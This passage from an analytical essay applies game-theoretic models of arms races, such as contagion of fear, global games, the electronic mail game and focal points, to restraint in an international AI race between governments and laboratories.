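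Their Theorem 1 assumes that even the highest possible cost is below *d*, so any government would race if it were certain its rival would. If the multiplier condition holds and *μ* is above zero, however small, the only equilibrium is one in which everybody races. If the condition fails, an equilibrium with some restraint exists when *μ* is small enough.

The first part follows by contradiction. Suppose that some restraint survived and both sides used the same cut-off, *c*\*. A government exactly at the cut-off must find racing and restraint equally good, which means

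*c*\* = (1 − *F*(*c*\*))*μ* + *F*(*c*\*)*d*.

Since some governments hold back, the first term on the right is positive. So *c*\* must be greater than *F*(*c*\*)*d*, which the multiplier condition rules out. If the two sides used different cut-offs, the same contradiction would arise for the side with the lower cut-off, because its rival would race more often than that side does, giving it even more reason to race.

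For the second part, suppose the condition fails at some cost. When *μ* is small, a government with that cost prefers to hold back even if it expects all governments with lower costs to race. A government with the highest possible cost prefers to race if it expects everyone else to. At some cost between these two, a government finds racing and holding back equally good, and that cost can serve as the cut-off in an equilibrium with restraint.

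### Two beliefs about a rival government

Suppose the distribution is *F*(*c*) = (*c*/8)³ instead. Committed racers are then only 0.2% of possible governments. They raise the cut-off from 1 to about 1.02, which adds almost no racers, and the contagion stops with the racing share still near 0.2%.

The even spread would suit a government that knows little more than the range of its rival's possible costs, and so thinks a cost below 4 is as likely as one above. With the second distribution, the chance of a cost below 4 is only one in eight. A government might believe this if it had good reason to think that racing would be painful for its rival, because of the expense, public opposition or its leaders' fear of losing control of AI.

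These two beliefs differ in the number of committed racers, but the decisive difference is whether they include a chain of possible governments, each slightly more reluctant to race than the last. Fear can't spread without that chain. If committed racers stay at 12.5% but every other possible government has a cost of at least 3, no other government is frightened into racing, because committed racers alone can frighten only governments with costs below 2.125. An intelligence service that asked only whether the rival's leaders were fanatics would miss whether leaders who aren't fanatics are mildly or strongly reluctant to race, which also matters.

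Even with the second distribution, everyone still races if everyone expects a race, because the highest possible cost is below *d*. The tipping point is about 66%. If each side thinks the other is less likely than that to race, further rounds of reasoning lower the share that races towards 0.2%. If each thinks the other is more likely than that to race, the share rises to 100%. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) give an example from Thucydides of diplomats encouraging such expectations. Envoys from Corcyra told the Athenians that war with Sparta was coming anyway, so they should gain an ally first. Corinthian envoys scolded the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Both sides became convinced that war was imminent, and they went to war.

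*The Hobbesian Trap* also drops the assumption that every government would race against a certain racer. With costs spread evenly up to a maximum *c̄* that is greater than *d*, the contagion stops at a cut-off of

*μc̄* / (*c̄* − (*d* − *μ*)).

If *d* falls from 10 to 5 in the running example, 37.5% of possible governments would hold back even if they were certain the other side would race. The cut-off is then 2, and only 25% race, compared with all of them when *d* is 10. Jervis's advice to make states less vulnerable to being cheated has a much larger effect here than it would if each side considered only its own critical probability.

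### How well the assumptions fit AI

The model assumes the two sides' costs of racing are independent, so a government can't infer its rival's cost from its own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption for weapons by arguing that prestige, domestic constituencies and leaders' other priorities are particular to each country. Much of that applies to AI, but governments also read the same research on its dangers, so an alarming discovery could raise the cost of racing for both. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin that suggests such a common influence would not preserve restraint if the private differences between the two sides were still large enough.

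Better knowledge of even one side's preferences could make mutual restraint possible. Baliga and Sjöström remark that no contagion can occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Suppose country B's cost of 4 is common knowledge, while A's cost remains private. B can accept a 12.5% chance that A is a committed racer, since its critical probability is one in three. A knows this, so it can safely hold back unless it is a committed racer. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium outcome with a probability of 87.5%, up from zero when both costs were private. Common knowledge of B's cost would not help if that cost were 1.5, because everyone would then know that a 12.5% risk is enough to make B race.

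Restraint doesn't require full transparency either. If each side is 95% sure that the other's cost lies between 3.5 and 4.5, restraint can survive even if the other side would race in all of the remaining 5% of cases, because the cut-off rises no higher than 1.45. Two governments that have studied each other for years may well know more about each other than the even spread implies, which would make the theorem much less relevant to them.

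With AI, the private information may be about danger more than cost. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they lose some generality by making a government's private cost count equally whether its rival races or holds back. In the shared-catastrophe table, a government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, *q*, affects its choice only through the case in which the rival holds back. It races when

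*q* < 0.2 + 0.25*p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose each side thinks the other's estimate of the danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%. A quarter of possible governments are then committed racers, and the share that races climbs through 35%, 42%, 48%, 54%, 61% and 74% to 100%. If the estimates could go as high as 100%, the share would stop at about 31%. Disagreement about the danger can therefore also start the contagion, but the contagion can stop early if each side thinks the other might be extremely worried.

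The assumption that both sides choose once and simultaneously is harder to accept. Fearon, a political scientist, says that models with a single round of arming, including Kydd's, are not well suited to studying how arming unfolds. The criticism applies at least as well to Baliga and Sjöström's model. AI programmes run for years, so a government can start cautiously, watch its rival and change course. The theorem fits best where a government must commit before it can learn what its rival has decided, as with a secret crash programme.

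The model also assumes that leaders follow a long chain of reasoning to its end. A government with a cost of 6 races only if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to race. After two rounds of reasoning, it estimates that chance at 42% and holds back. After a third, it estimates 60% and races. Leaders who stop early and trust their rivals to do the same might therefore avoid a race that perfectly rational leaders could not.

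### When reassurance is the wrong remedy

If fear drives the race, making the rival less afraid can end it. Baliga and Sjöström show that even talk alone can help when committed racers are rare. The opposing view, which Jervis called the deterrence model, holds that reassurance will make things worse. Glaser (1992) lists its assumptions in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*: the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, already understands that the defender is peaceful, reads concessions as weakness, and takes weakness on one issue as a sign of weakness on others. Such a rival is not arming out of fear, so restraint only gives it a chance to exploit the defender.

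Jervis warns that people who understand the security dilemma may see it where it doesn't exist. In the 1930s, British leaders thought Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted security, but it helped to destroy Europe. Baliga and Sjöström say they assume that distrust is the cause of conflict, so they cannot settle whether it is.

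In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) examine when conflict is more likely to come from lost trust and when from failed deterrence. They model two sides that can each claim disputed territory. If only one makes a claim, the other can give way or fight. When fighting would do little harm and the first mover has a large advantage, each side is more inclined to make a claim if it expects the other to, and conflict comes from lost trust. When fighting would do great harm, each side would rather give way to the other's claim than fight. This makes claiming attractive, and conflict comes from failed deterrence, as in the game of chicken.

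A race for a decisive lead in AI looks more like the first case. It would be more like the second, chicken, if two racers were likely to ruin each other and either could escape by giving way. The danger of an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself make the race a game of chicken, because a side that gives way may still suffer a catastrophe that its rival causes alone.

A rival can also be both greedy and insecure, a combination that Glaser says the two models overlook. Threats may then increase its fear, while concessions may encourage its ambition. Ambition also does not prove the deterrence model right. Glaser points out that even if Germany wanted war in 1914, a critic of the spiral model would still have to show that insecurity was not the reason. Similarly, a government that says it intends to lead the world in AI may be seeking dominance, or it may fear what a rival would do with the lead.

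With Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs, a government's best choice can depend on how likely its rival is to be a committed racer. Suppose a government with a racing cost of 4 could convince any rival that it would hold back, and every rival except a committed racer would then be willing to hold back too. The government should hold back if the chance of a committed racer is one in eight, but it should race if the chance is above one in three, however convincing its reassurances are.

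## Noisy signals about danger and rival strength

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government knows its own cost of racing and has to guess its rival's. With AI, much of that cost may be the same for both. A hasty training run is probably about as dangerous in one country as in the other, and neither government knows how dangerous. Each judges the danger from its own tests and accidents and from the scientists it trusts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Small disagreements such as these can determine which of the stag hunt's two equilibria occurs.

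### Two readings of one cost

Game theorists call this situation a global game, in which the players face the same unknown payoffs and each sees them with its own small error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) first studied such games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, and Morris and Shin (2000) explain them in *Global Games* with an example of two investors that applies directly to the race.

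Both sides know that *d* (the loss from holding back alone) is still 10 and *μ* (the advantage of racing alone) is still 1. The cost of racing, *c*, is the same for both. If they knew it exactly, they would race when it was below 1 and hold back when it was above 10. In between, mutual racing and mutual restraint would both be equilibria, and the payoffs would not determine which one occurred.

Now suppose neither side knows *c*. Each side sees *c* plus its own random error, and both errors come from the same distribution. Before these readings, both sides thought every cost equally likely. Suppose also that each side races when its reading is below some cut-off *k* and holds back when it is above. What should side A expect if its reading is exactly *k*?

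B will race if its reading is below *k*, which here means below A's. The gap between the two readings is the gap between the two errors, and that is as likely to be positive as negative. Nor can A learn from its own reading whether its error was high or low, because it had no reason to expect one cost more than another. So A thinks B equally likely to race or hold back. Racing is then worth *μ*/2 − *k* on average and restraint is worth −*d*/2. A player at the cut-off must find the two equally good, which gives

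*k* = (*d* + *μ*) / 2 = 5.5.

The result doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Even if each side's reading is almost perfect, a side whose reading is at the cut-off can't tell whether its rival's reading is above or below it.

This shows that 5.5 works as a cut-off, but not that it is the only one. To show that, we can start with a side that reads a cost below 1, which races whatever it expects its rival to do. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and A reads a cost of 2, A thinks there is a 24% chance that B's reading is below 1. That is above the critical probability at a cost of 2, which is 11%, so A races as well. B can work this out, so it also races at somewhat higher readings. The same argument works downwards from 10, since a side that reads a higher cost than that holds back whatever it expects.

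| Step | Races at any reading below | Holds back at any reading above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Limit | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The two columns meet at 5.5, so only one strategy survives. Racing also stops being risk-dominant at that point. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in any two-player, two-choice game of this kind, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. Risk dominance only measured how fragile restraint was in the simple stag hunt, but with slightly noisy readings it can be used to predict what the players will do.

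Leaders don't have to follow the whole chain of steps to get there. Morris and Shin point out that a much cruder procedure leads to the same choice: estimate the cost, treat the rival as equally likely to do either thing, and pick the better option. (Whether real people behave like this is a question for laboratory experiments.)

### Small news, large effects

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, each side races with a probability of 98% when the true danger is 5.3 and 2% when it is 5.7. An increase in danger of less than a tenth therefore turns a near-certain race into near-certain restraint, even though neither side has become friendlier or values winning any less. When the danger is exactly 5.5, each side is as likely to race as not, so half the time one races while the other holds back, which is the worst result for the side that holds back.

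For costs between 1 and 5.5, the model predicts that both sides race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint and it would be an equilibrium if they knew the cost exactly. They would restrain themselves if greater danger raised the cost above 5.5. Making falling behind less harmful also favours restraint, because lowering *d* from 10 to 5 lowers the cut-off from 5.5 to 3.

The fear that spreads from committed racers in Baliga and Sjöström's model works differently, because a government there learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. Their 2017 paper also reaches a single equilibrium, but by assuming a lot of uncertainty about the rival rather than very little. If the two costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, governments race below a cost of 4, and a government at that cut-off thinks its rival is only one-third likely to race. That chance depends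 on how the costs are spread. A government that discovers its own racing is more dangerous than it thought may stop, but if costs are independent, its rival carries on as before. If the danger is common to both, the government has reason to think its rival has probably seen something similar.

### Where the argument can fail

The reasoning in the table needs a starting point at both ends. Racing spreads upwards from costs so low that a side would race even if its rival held back, and restraint spreads downwards from costs so high that a side would hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Without costs above 10, the reasoning in the right-hand column could not begin, and both sides racing at every reading would remain an equilibrium.

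With AI, the danger may also fall on the side that holds back. In the earlier shared-catastrophe table, racing against a racer was better than restraint by 25, however likely a catastrophe was. If governments' readings of the danger are slightly noisy, that advantage leads both to race whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. Above 45%, both restraint and a race are possible, so more alarming evidence may not end a race. A clean switch from racing to restraint returns only if a second racer adds so much danger that a frightened government would stay out even while its rival raced.

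The example also has only two players with two choices each. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any number of players and choices. One outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on the details of the errors. With several AI companies choosing among many speeds, there may well be a sharp threshold, but averaging two numbers is unlikely to give it.

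### When more weapons keep the peace

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) use a global game to study surprise attacks. In each period, two armed groups choose whether to keep the peace or attack, and each has a slightly noisy view of what peace is worth. The paper separates two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is the gain from attacking a rival that is about to attack, compared with being caught unprepared.

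If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. If that knowledge is even slightly noisy, equally armed groups can keep the peace only if the two motives add up to less than zero. The same rule applies in the AI example. At a cost of 4, racing loses 3 against a restrained rival and gains 6 against one that races, so the sum is positive and both race.

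More weapons make war worse for everyone, which weakens the predatory motive. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than the attacker, and this strengthens the preemptive motive. In the following invented example, lasting peace is worth 10 to each side.

| Weapons | Strike first | Both strike | Struck first | Predatory motive | Preemptive motive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
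| Light | 6 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −2 (peace) |
| Intermediate | 5 | 1 | −6 | −5 | 7 | +2 (war) |
| Extremely destructive | −20 | −21 | −22 | −30 | 1 | −29 (peace) |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this pattern to reconcile the common beliefs that nuclear weapons helped to keep the Cold War cold and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. They show that the two beliefs are consistent but don't test either. The peaceful last row also depends on the assumption that with huge arsenals it hardly matters who strikes first. Advanced AI would resemble the middle row if a short lead let one side disarm the other, and the last row if both sides could still ruin each other after one had pulled ahead.

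Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. When the groups differ, the test is whether the product of their losses from attacking a peaceful rival exceeds the product of their gains from preempting. Suppose two equal groups would each lose 4 by attacking a peaceful rival and gain 5 by preempting. They fight, because 4 × 4 is less than 5 × 5. If one group becomes much stronger, it might lose only 2 by attacking a peaceful rival, while the weaker group would lose 8. But striking first now makes little difference to who wins, so each might gain only 2 by preempting. They stay at peace, because 2 × 8 is more than 2 × 2. This doesn't justify letting one side disarm the other, because the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

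A promise of outside help after war breaks out also has two opposing effects. It encourages attack by shortening the punishment an attacker can expect, but it makes being caught unprepared less terrible. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the promise is most useful when the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. If an AI lead compounds over time, a credible promise to share its benefits with the side left behind might calm a race for the same reason.

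### Why a good public estimate can bring back both outcomes

So far each side has had only its own reading. Morris and Shin add a public estimate, which both sides see and know that the other sees. If this estimate is precise enough, it makes behaviour harder to predict.

In a version of the same race, private errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a public report puts the cost at 5.5. If the report's error has a standard deviation of 3, there is still a single cut-off. If that standard deviation is 1, Morris and Shin's condition for a single equilibrium fails. In one equilibrium, each side holds back unless its overall estimate of the cost, which combines the report with its private reading, is close to 1. In another, each side races unless that estimate is close to 10.

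Suppose A's overall estimate is 3. A knows that B has seen the same report of 5.5 and that B's private reading is probably less extreme than its own, so it thinks there is only about a 2% chance that B's estimate is below 3. If both sides used a cut-off of 3, A would be at the cut-off but almost sure that B would hold back. A no longer faces the even odds that produced the single answer, so an expectation of either restraint or racing can sustain itself again.

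For there to be a single equilibrium, the standard deviation of the private readings has to be small relative to the *square* of the public reading's standard deviation. With a public standard deviation of 1, cutting the private one from 1 to 0.2 restores the single equilibrium. Better secret intelligence about the danger could therefore end restraint that depended on a good public report if the danger was below 5.5, or rule out a race if it was above 5.5.

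If both governments read a respected scientific assessment of AI risk, they would thus have a chance of restraint at levels of danger where private evidence alone would lead them to race. The report wouldn't guarantee restraint, and the equilibrium would depend on how each expected the other to interpret it. Public news also carries extra weight when there is only one equilibrium. With a public standard deviation of 3, the private reading at which a side will hold back falls by about 0.56 when the reported cost rises by 1. The report's evidence about the danger would justify a reduction of only 0.11, and the rest comes from knowing that the rival has read it too.

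### Does it help to know the rival's strength?

Rivals try to estimate each other's capability as well as the danger. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer. In their model, both states are already racing and choose only how careful to be, so it is not a stag hunt.

Each state starts with a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety subtracts from performance in the race, and the state with the better performance is more likely to win. The winner puts the technology into use. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. Enmity measures how bad it is for a state to see its rival succeed, and decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance improves the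 chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2 and a 73% chance at 10.

They compare three conditions:

- Capabilities are unknown, so a state does not know even its own.
- Capabilities are private, so each state knows only its own.
- Capabilities are public, so each state knows both.

The unknown condition is always at least as safe as the private one. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting corners would help, and it knows its rival can't tell either. Most states have some idea of their own strength, though, so the comparison between private and public capabilities matters more. Which of those is safer depends on decisiveness. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, public capabilities are safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

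When capabilities are private, the risk comes from states that know they are weak. They fear that their rival is stronger and cut corners to compensate, even if the rival is just as weak. Public knowledge removes that fear when the states are far apart, because the laggard sees that it can't catch up and the leader sees that it has room to be careful. But it also shows states when they are close, and then the leader takes more risk. In a perfectly decisive race with enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts 90%. If luck plays a larger part, near-equals gain much less by cutting corners, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge.

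In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public knowledge could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depended on assuming that the better performer always wins. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done. If they are right, openness about AI capabilities helps most early and could do harm near the end if the race is close. They also find that the race is more dangerous in all three conditions when the loser's carelessness contributes to the risk. This version probably fits AI better than the basic one, since a company in second place also releases its models.

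The historical cases that Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite are more suggestive than conclusive. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the two powers were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the missile race as their example of private information, but states in their model judge the odds correctly despite their uncertainty, whereas the Air Force was wrong and the Soviet Union had encouraged its mistake.

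### What AI rivals can see

| Signal | Who sees it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Everyone | They may lag behind what the developer has in private |
| Benchmark scores | Everyone, once published | Developers choose which to publish and may train towards the test |
| Chip counts | Partly public | They measure resources, not how well or for what purpose a developer uses them |
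| Intelligence estimates | One government | Rivals may bluff, and agencies may exaggerate |
| Internal safety tests | The developer | It can keep alarming or revealing results to itself |

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's deployed capabilities are public, but its internal ones are often private and become known only after a delay. A comparison of released models may therefore suggest that rivals are level when one is well ahead, or far apart when the one behind is about to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so these signals may become less reliable just as they become more important.

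A bias is more dangerous when rivals don't suspect it, because they can correct for one they know about, for instance by discounting a developer's favourite benchmark. Suppose both sides overestimate each other's strength and so put the loss from holding back alone at 14 instead of 10. The cut-off in the global game rises from 5.5 to 7.5, so at a danger of 6.5 they would now race, even though they have judged the danger correctly. Albert Einstein, whose warnings helped start the American atomic bomb programme, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

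A warning about danger can also reveal a rival's strength. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while others repaired them. Competitors learned about the vulnerabilities and also that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger and a competitor that decides whether to speed up in response. A confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the competitor also has reason to fear that it is behind.

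Suppose catching up is worth 10 to the competitor if the other laboratory has reached a milestone and 2 if it hasn't, while speeding up reduces the competitor's payoff by 3. Without a confirmed danger, the competitor speeds up if it thinks the chance of a milestone is above 12.5%. If the warning makes it expect to lose another 3 by rushing, that threshold rises to 50%. A warning that raised its estimate from 10% to 30% would not change its pace, while one that raised it to 70% would make it speed up despite the danger. Laboratories with valuable leads have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so Ding expects them to withhold warnings more often.

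Some evidence suggests that companies react to such signals. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid-flow equations, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But these were rumours of progress, not safety warnings, and Ding acknowledges that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

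Ding shows that a laboratory's warnings lower the expected risk of an accident, even when they make the competitor hurry, if the laboratory publishes only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it did not expect a warning to lower the risk. Outside rewards can undo this guarantee, because a larger reward brings more warnings but can also make the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

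## Common knowledge, public events and focal points

Suppose a government finds that a new way of training AI is dangerous and sends its rival a warning, which arrives. Both governments now know about the danger and would prefer mutual restraint. They may still race, because the sender can't be sure the warning arrived, and the receiver can't be sure the sender knows it did. Common knowledge of the danger would remove these doubts, but messages that sometimes get lost never fully establish it, and even a small shortfall can prevent restraint.

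### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes two players who must coordinate although only one of them learns which game they are in. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyze the same problem using two generals planning an attack, and their example is easy to apply to an AI race.

Government A tests a new training method that is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the first stag hunt, so a side races when it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above one in three. If it is harmless, racing has no downside and each side does best to race whatever the other does. Only A sees the results. If they show danger, A's computer automatically warns B's, B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of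 being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

| What a side has seen | What it fears | Chance of that | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: nothing | The method is harmless, so A is racing | 91% | Race |
| A: danger, but no confirmation | B never got the warning | 53% | Race |
| B: the warning, but nothing after it | A never got the confirmation | 53% | Race |
| A: one confirmation, but nothing after it | B never got A's second message | 53% | Race |

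Each row depends on the one above it. When A hears nothing back, either its warning or B's confirmation was lost. A lost warning is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can be lost only if the warning arrived. If B never got the warning, B is racing. The chance of that is 53%, well above the one-in-three threshold, so A races even though it knows of the danger from its own tests. B can work this out, so it races unless it is confident that A received its confirmation. The same reasoning applies down the rest of the table.

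Even if twenty messages arrive, so that both sides know of the danger, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, they still race. More reliable computers don't help either, since a 1% failure rate only lowers the 53% to 50.3%.

The argument holds only if racing is the better choice when the rival is about as likely to race as to hold back. If the loss from holding back alone were 5 instead of 10, a side would race only if it thought its rival was more than 75% likely to race, and A could safely hold back without any confirmation. Morris and Shin report more generally that, in a symmetric version of the generals' game, if the cooperative choice is risk-dominant and conditions are likely enough to favour it, the players can nearly always coordinate, however badly their messages are organised.

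### When shared belief is good enough

Without the confirmations, A sends one warning, which still has a 10% chance of going astray, and nobody expects a reply. A can hold back because it thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will miss the warning and race. If the warning arrives, B can hold back too, because it knows that A is holding back. When the method is dangerous, both sides hold back 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, A holds back alone and loses 10, but the risk is worth taking.

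Fewer messages work better because once A expects a confirmation, not getting one makes A much less sure that B got the warning. When A sends a single warning and expects no reply, A learns nothing from B's silence.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, distinguished the two cases using common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. Common knowledge is essentially the case where *p* is 1. If each side strictly prefers its part in an equilibrium under common knowledge, the equilibrium also holds under common *p*-belief when *p* is high enough. In the running example, *p* must be at least two thirds, which is one minus the critical probability. After a single warning arrives, the danger is common 0.9-belief. In the endless exchange,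 it never becomes even common ½-belief, however many messages get through.

Restraint therefore requires confidence at every level of belief, though not perfect communication. A government could have excellent evidence of the danger and of its rival's alarm, and still race because it doubted that the rival knew how alarmed the government itself was.

Uncertainty about timing can have the same effect. Morris and Shin consider messages that always arrive, but either immediately or after a short delay. Suppose A's warning reaches B either immediately or a day later, with equal probability, and B plans to slow down a week after receiving it. A week after sending the warning, A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has slowed down. Racing is the better choice at those odds, so A waits another day. B expects this and also waits longer, since it doesn't know exactly when A sent the warning. Whatever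 delays they plan, one of them gains by waiting a little longer, so neither ever slows down. The problem arises only when they have no shared clock, and a fixed calendar date for slowing down would solve it.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Each has a plain counterpart in AI:

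- Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Washington may not know whether Beijing would race even if America held back.
- Misperception is imperfect observation of what a rival does. A company stops training its next model but keeps its data centre busy serving customers, and a competitor that sees the power consumption concludes that training continues.
- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what a rival has seen or how far it trusts you. The company has slowed down but can't tell whether its competitor noticed. When the competitor buys more chips, it may be answering a race that it wrongly thinks it saw, or it may have meant to race all along.

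Better satellite pictures might correct the misperception but not the misunderstanding, because the company would also have to know that its competitor had the pictures and had read them correctly.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model these doubts in a repeated game in which two sides take turns moving first. The first mover races or holds back, and the second mover observes that choice before making its own, sometimes mistaking restraint for racing but never racing for restraint. Either side may be committed to racing. A side that isn't has stag-hunt preferences and considers only the current round.

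Suppose the payoffs are those of the running example, restraint has a 5% chance of being misread as racing, and each side initially has a 10% chance of being a committed racer. The first mover then holds back if it thinks its rival is less than about 37% likely to be a committed racer. Now suppose neither side is a committed racer, and A moves first and holds back, but B misreads this as racing. B's estimate of the chance that A is a committed racer rises from 10% to 69%, so B races when it is B's turn to move first.

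If A knows about B's mistake, it understands why B is racing and keeps its own estimate at 10%. Starting with its next turn, A holds back until B reads its move correctly. A committed racer never holds back, so one correct reading permanently convinces B that A is not one. The spiral is short, and both sides end up in lasting restraint.

If A doesn't know about the mistake, it sees only that B is racing. B might be a committed racer, B might have misread A, or A might be misreading B. A's estimate rises to 53%, so it races too. Each side now sees what it expected, and neither tries restraint again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this permanent spiral a trap. The trap depends heavily on the assumption that nobody looks past the current round. A government that cared about later rounds might hold back once to find out what its rival would do.

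In the third version, mistakes are again private, but each side remembers only the other's latest move, as a new government might if it knew the present state of relations but not how they got there. Racing then reveals less as time passes, because an old mistake has had more chances to start it. In the example, after five rounds, the side whose turn it is tries restraint regardless of what it has just seen, and the two stay at peace until the next misreading starts another spiral.

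| Chance of misreading | Initial chance of a committed racer | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds with any racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 19 | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 2 | 7% |

The shares apply when neither side is actually a committed racer. Making misreadings five times rarer reduces racing less than halving the initial mistrust does. When misreadings are rare, a side that sees racing takes it as stronger evidence of a committed racer, so each spiral lasts longer. As misreadings become rarer still, the share of rounds with racing approaches 8.6%, not zero. Kydd had predicted from a one-round model that tragic spirals would be a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over many rounds.

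They see such a cycle in Colombia's civil wars, which repeatedly stopped and restarted between 1851 and 1902. The pattern fits, though shifts in the parties' relative power could also produce it. Their more useful suggestion for AI is that international organisations may help most by letting countries recognise each other's misperceptions. If B had a regular way to tell A what it thought it had seen, A could learn of B's mistake and respond to it as a mistake.

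### Lines that stand out

Even two sides that trust each other and communicate well must agree on what counts as restraint. There are many possible limits on AI, and if the two sides keep to different ones, either may think the other is racing.

Schelling studied how people solve such problems without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he describes asking people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better a time to meet than 11:40, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point. Focal points depend on a shared background, so New Yorkers might have chosen somewhere else, and a line that seems obvious in Washington may not seem so in Beijing.

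Schelling also asked why the armies of the Second World War didn't use poison gas on the battlefield. They could have settled on many partial rules, such as gas only in defence or only after a warning. A total ban needed no explanation, because it left no questions about how much gas was allowed, where or in what circumstances. It was also easy to tell when someone had broken it. A good limit on AI would likewise occur to both sides, need little interpretation, and let each side check the other's compliance.

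The rule closest to "no gas" is that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi publicly endorsed human control over that decision in November 2024. The rule marks a difference in kind, and people who know nothing about machine learning can understand it. But outsiders can hardly check compliance, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Following the rule also doesn't slow AI development. Each leader may well want a human in charge whatever the other does. If so, the rule was easy to agree on because neither side needed the other's promise.

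A limit on the computing power used to train a model would restrain much more. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Both figures are powers of ten, which are easier to converge on than a number like 3.7 × 10²⁵, though having two weakens each. Large training runs also need chips and electricity that outsiders can partly observe. But as algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so governments would have to keep revising the limit and argue about the new number each time.

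A ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would design and build their successors without people, seems to combine the advantages of the other two because it is easy to state and marks a point at which many people think developers could lose control. But the word "fully" leaves a loophole. A laboratory could employ one person to approve everything its systems proposed and say that it was complying. A rival could see very little of the research, since it would take place inside the company. The ban would be more useful if the two sides also agreed on which decisions people had to make and what records they had to keep, but this would make it less simple.

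### Why "slow down somewhat" is a weak line

A promise to slow down somewhat has the same defects as "some gas". Neither side knows what pace the other has in mind, and each can count almost any pace as keeping the promise. Morris and Shin give an example of how an arrangement to adjust the pace to the danger, which sounds more sensible, can unravel even when both sides are well informed.

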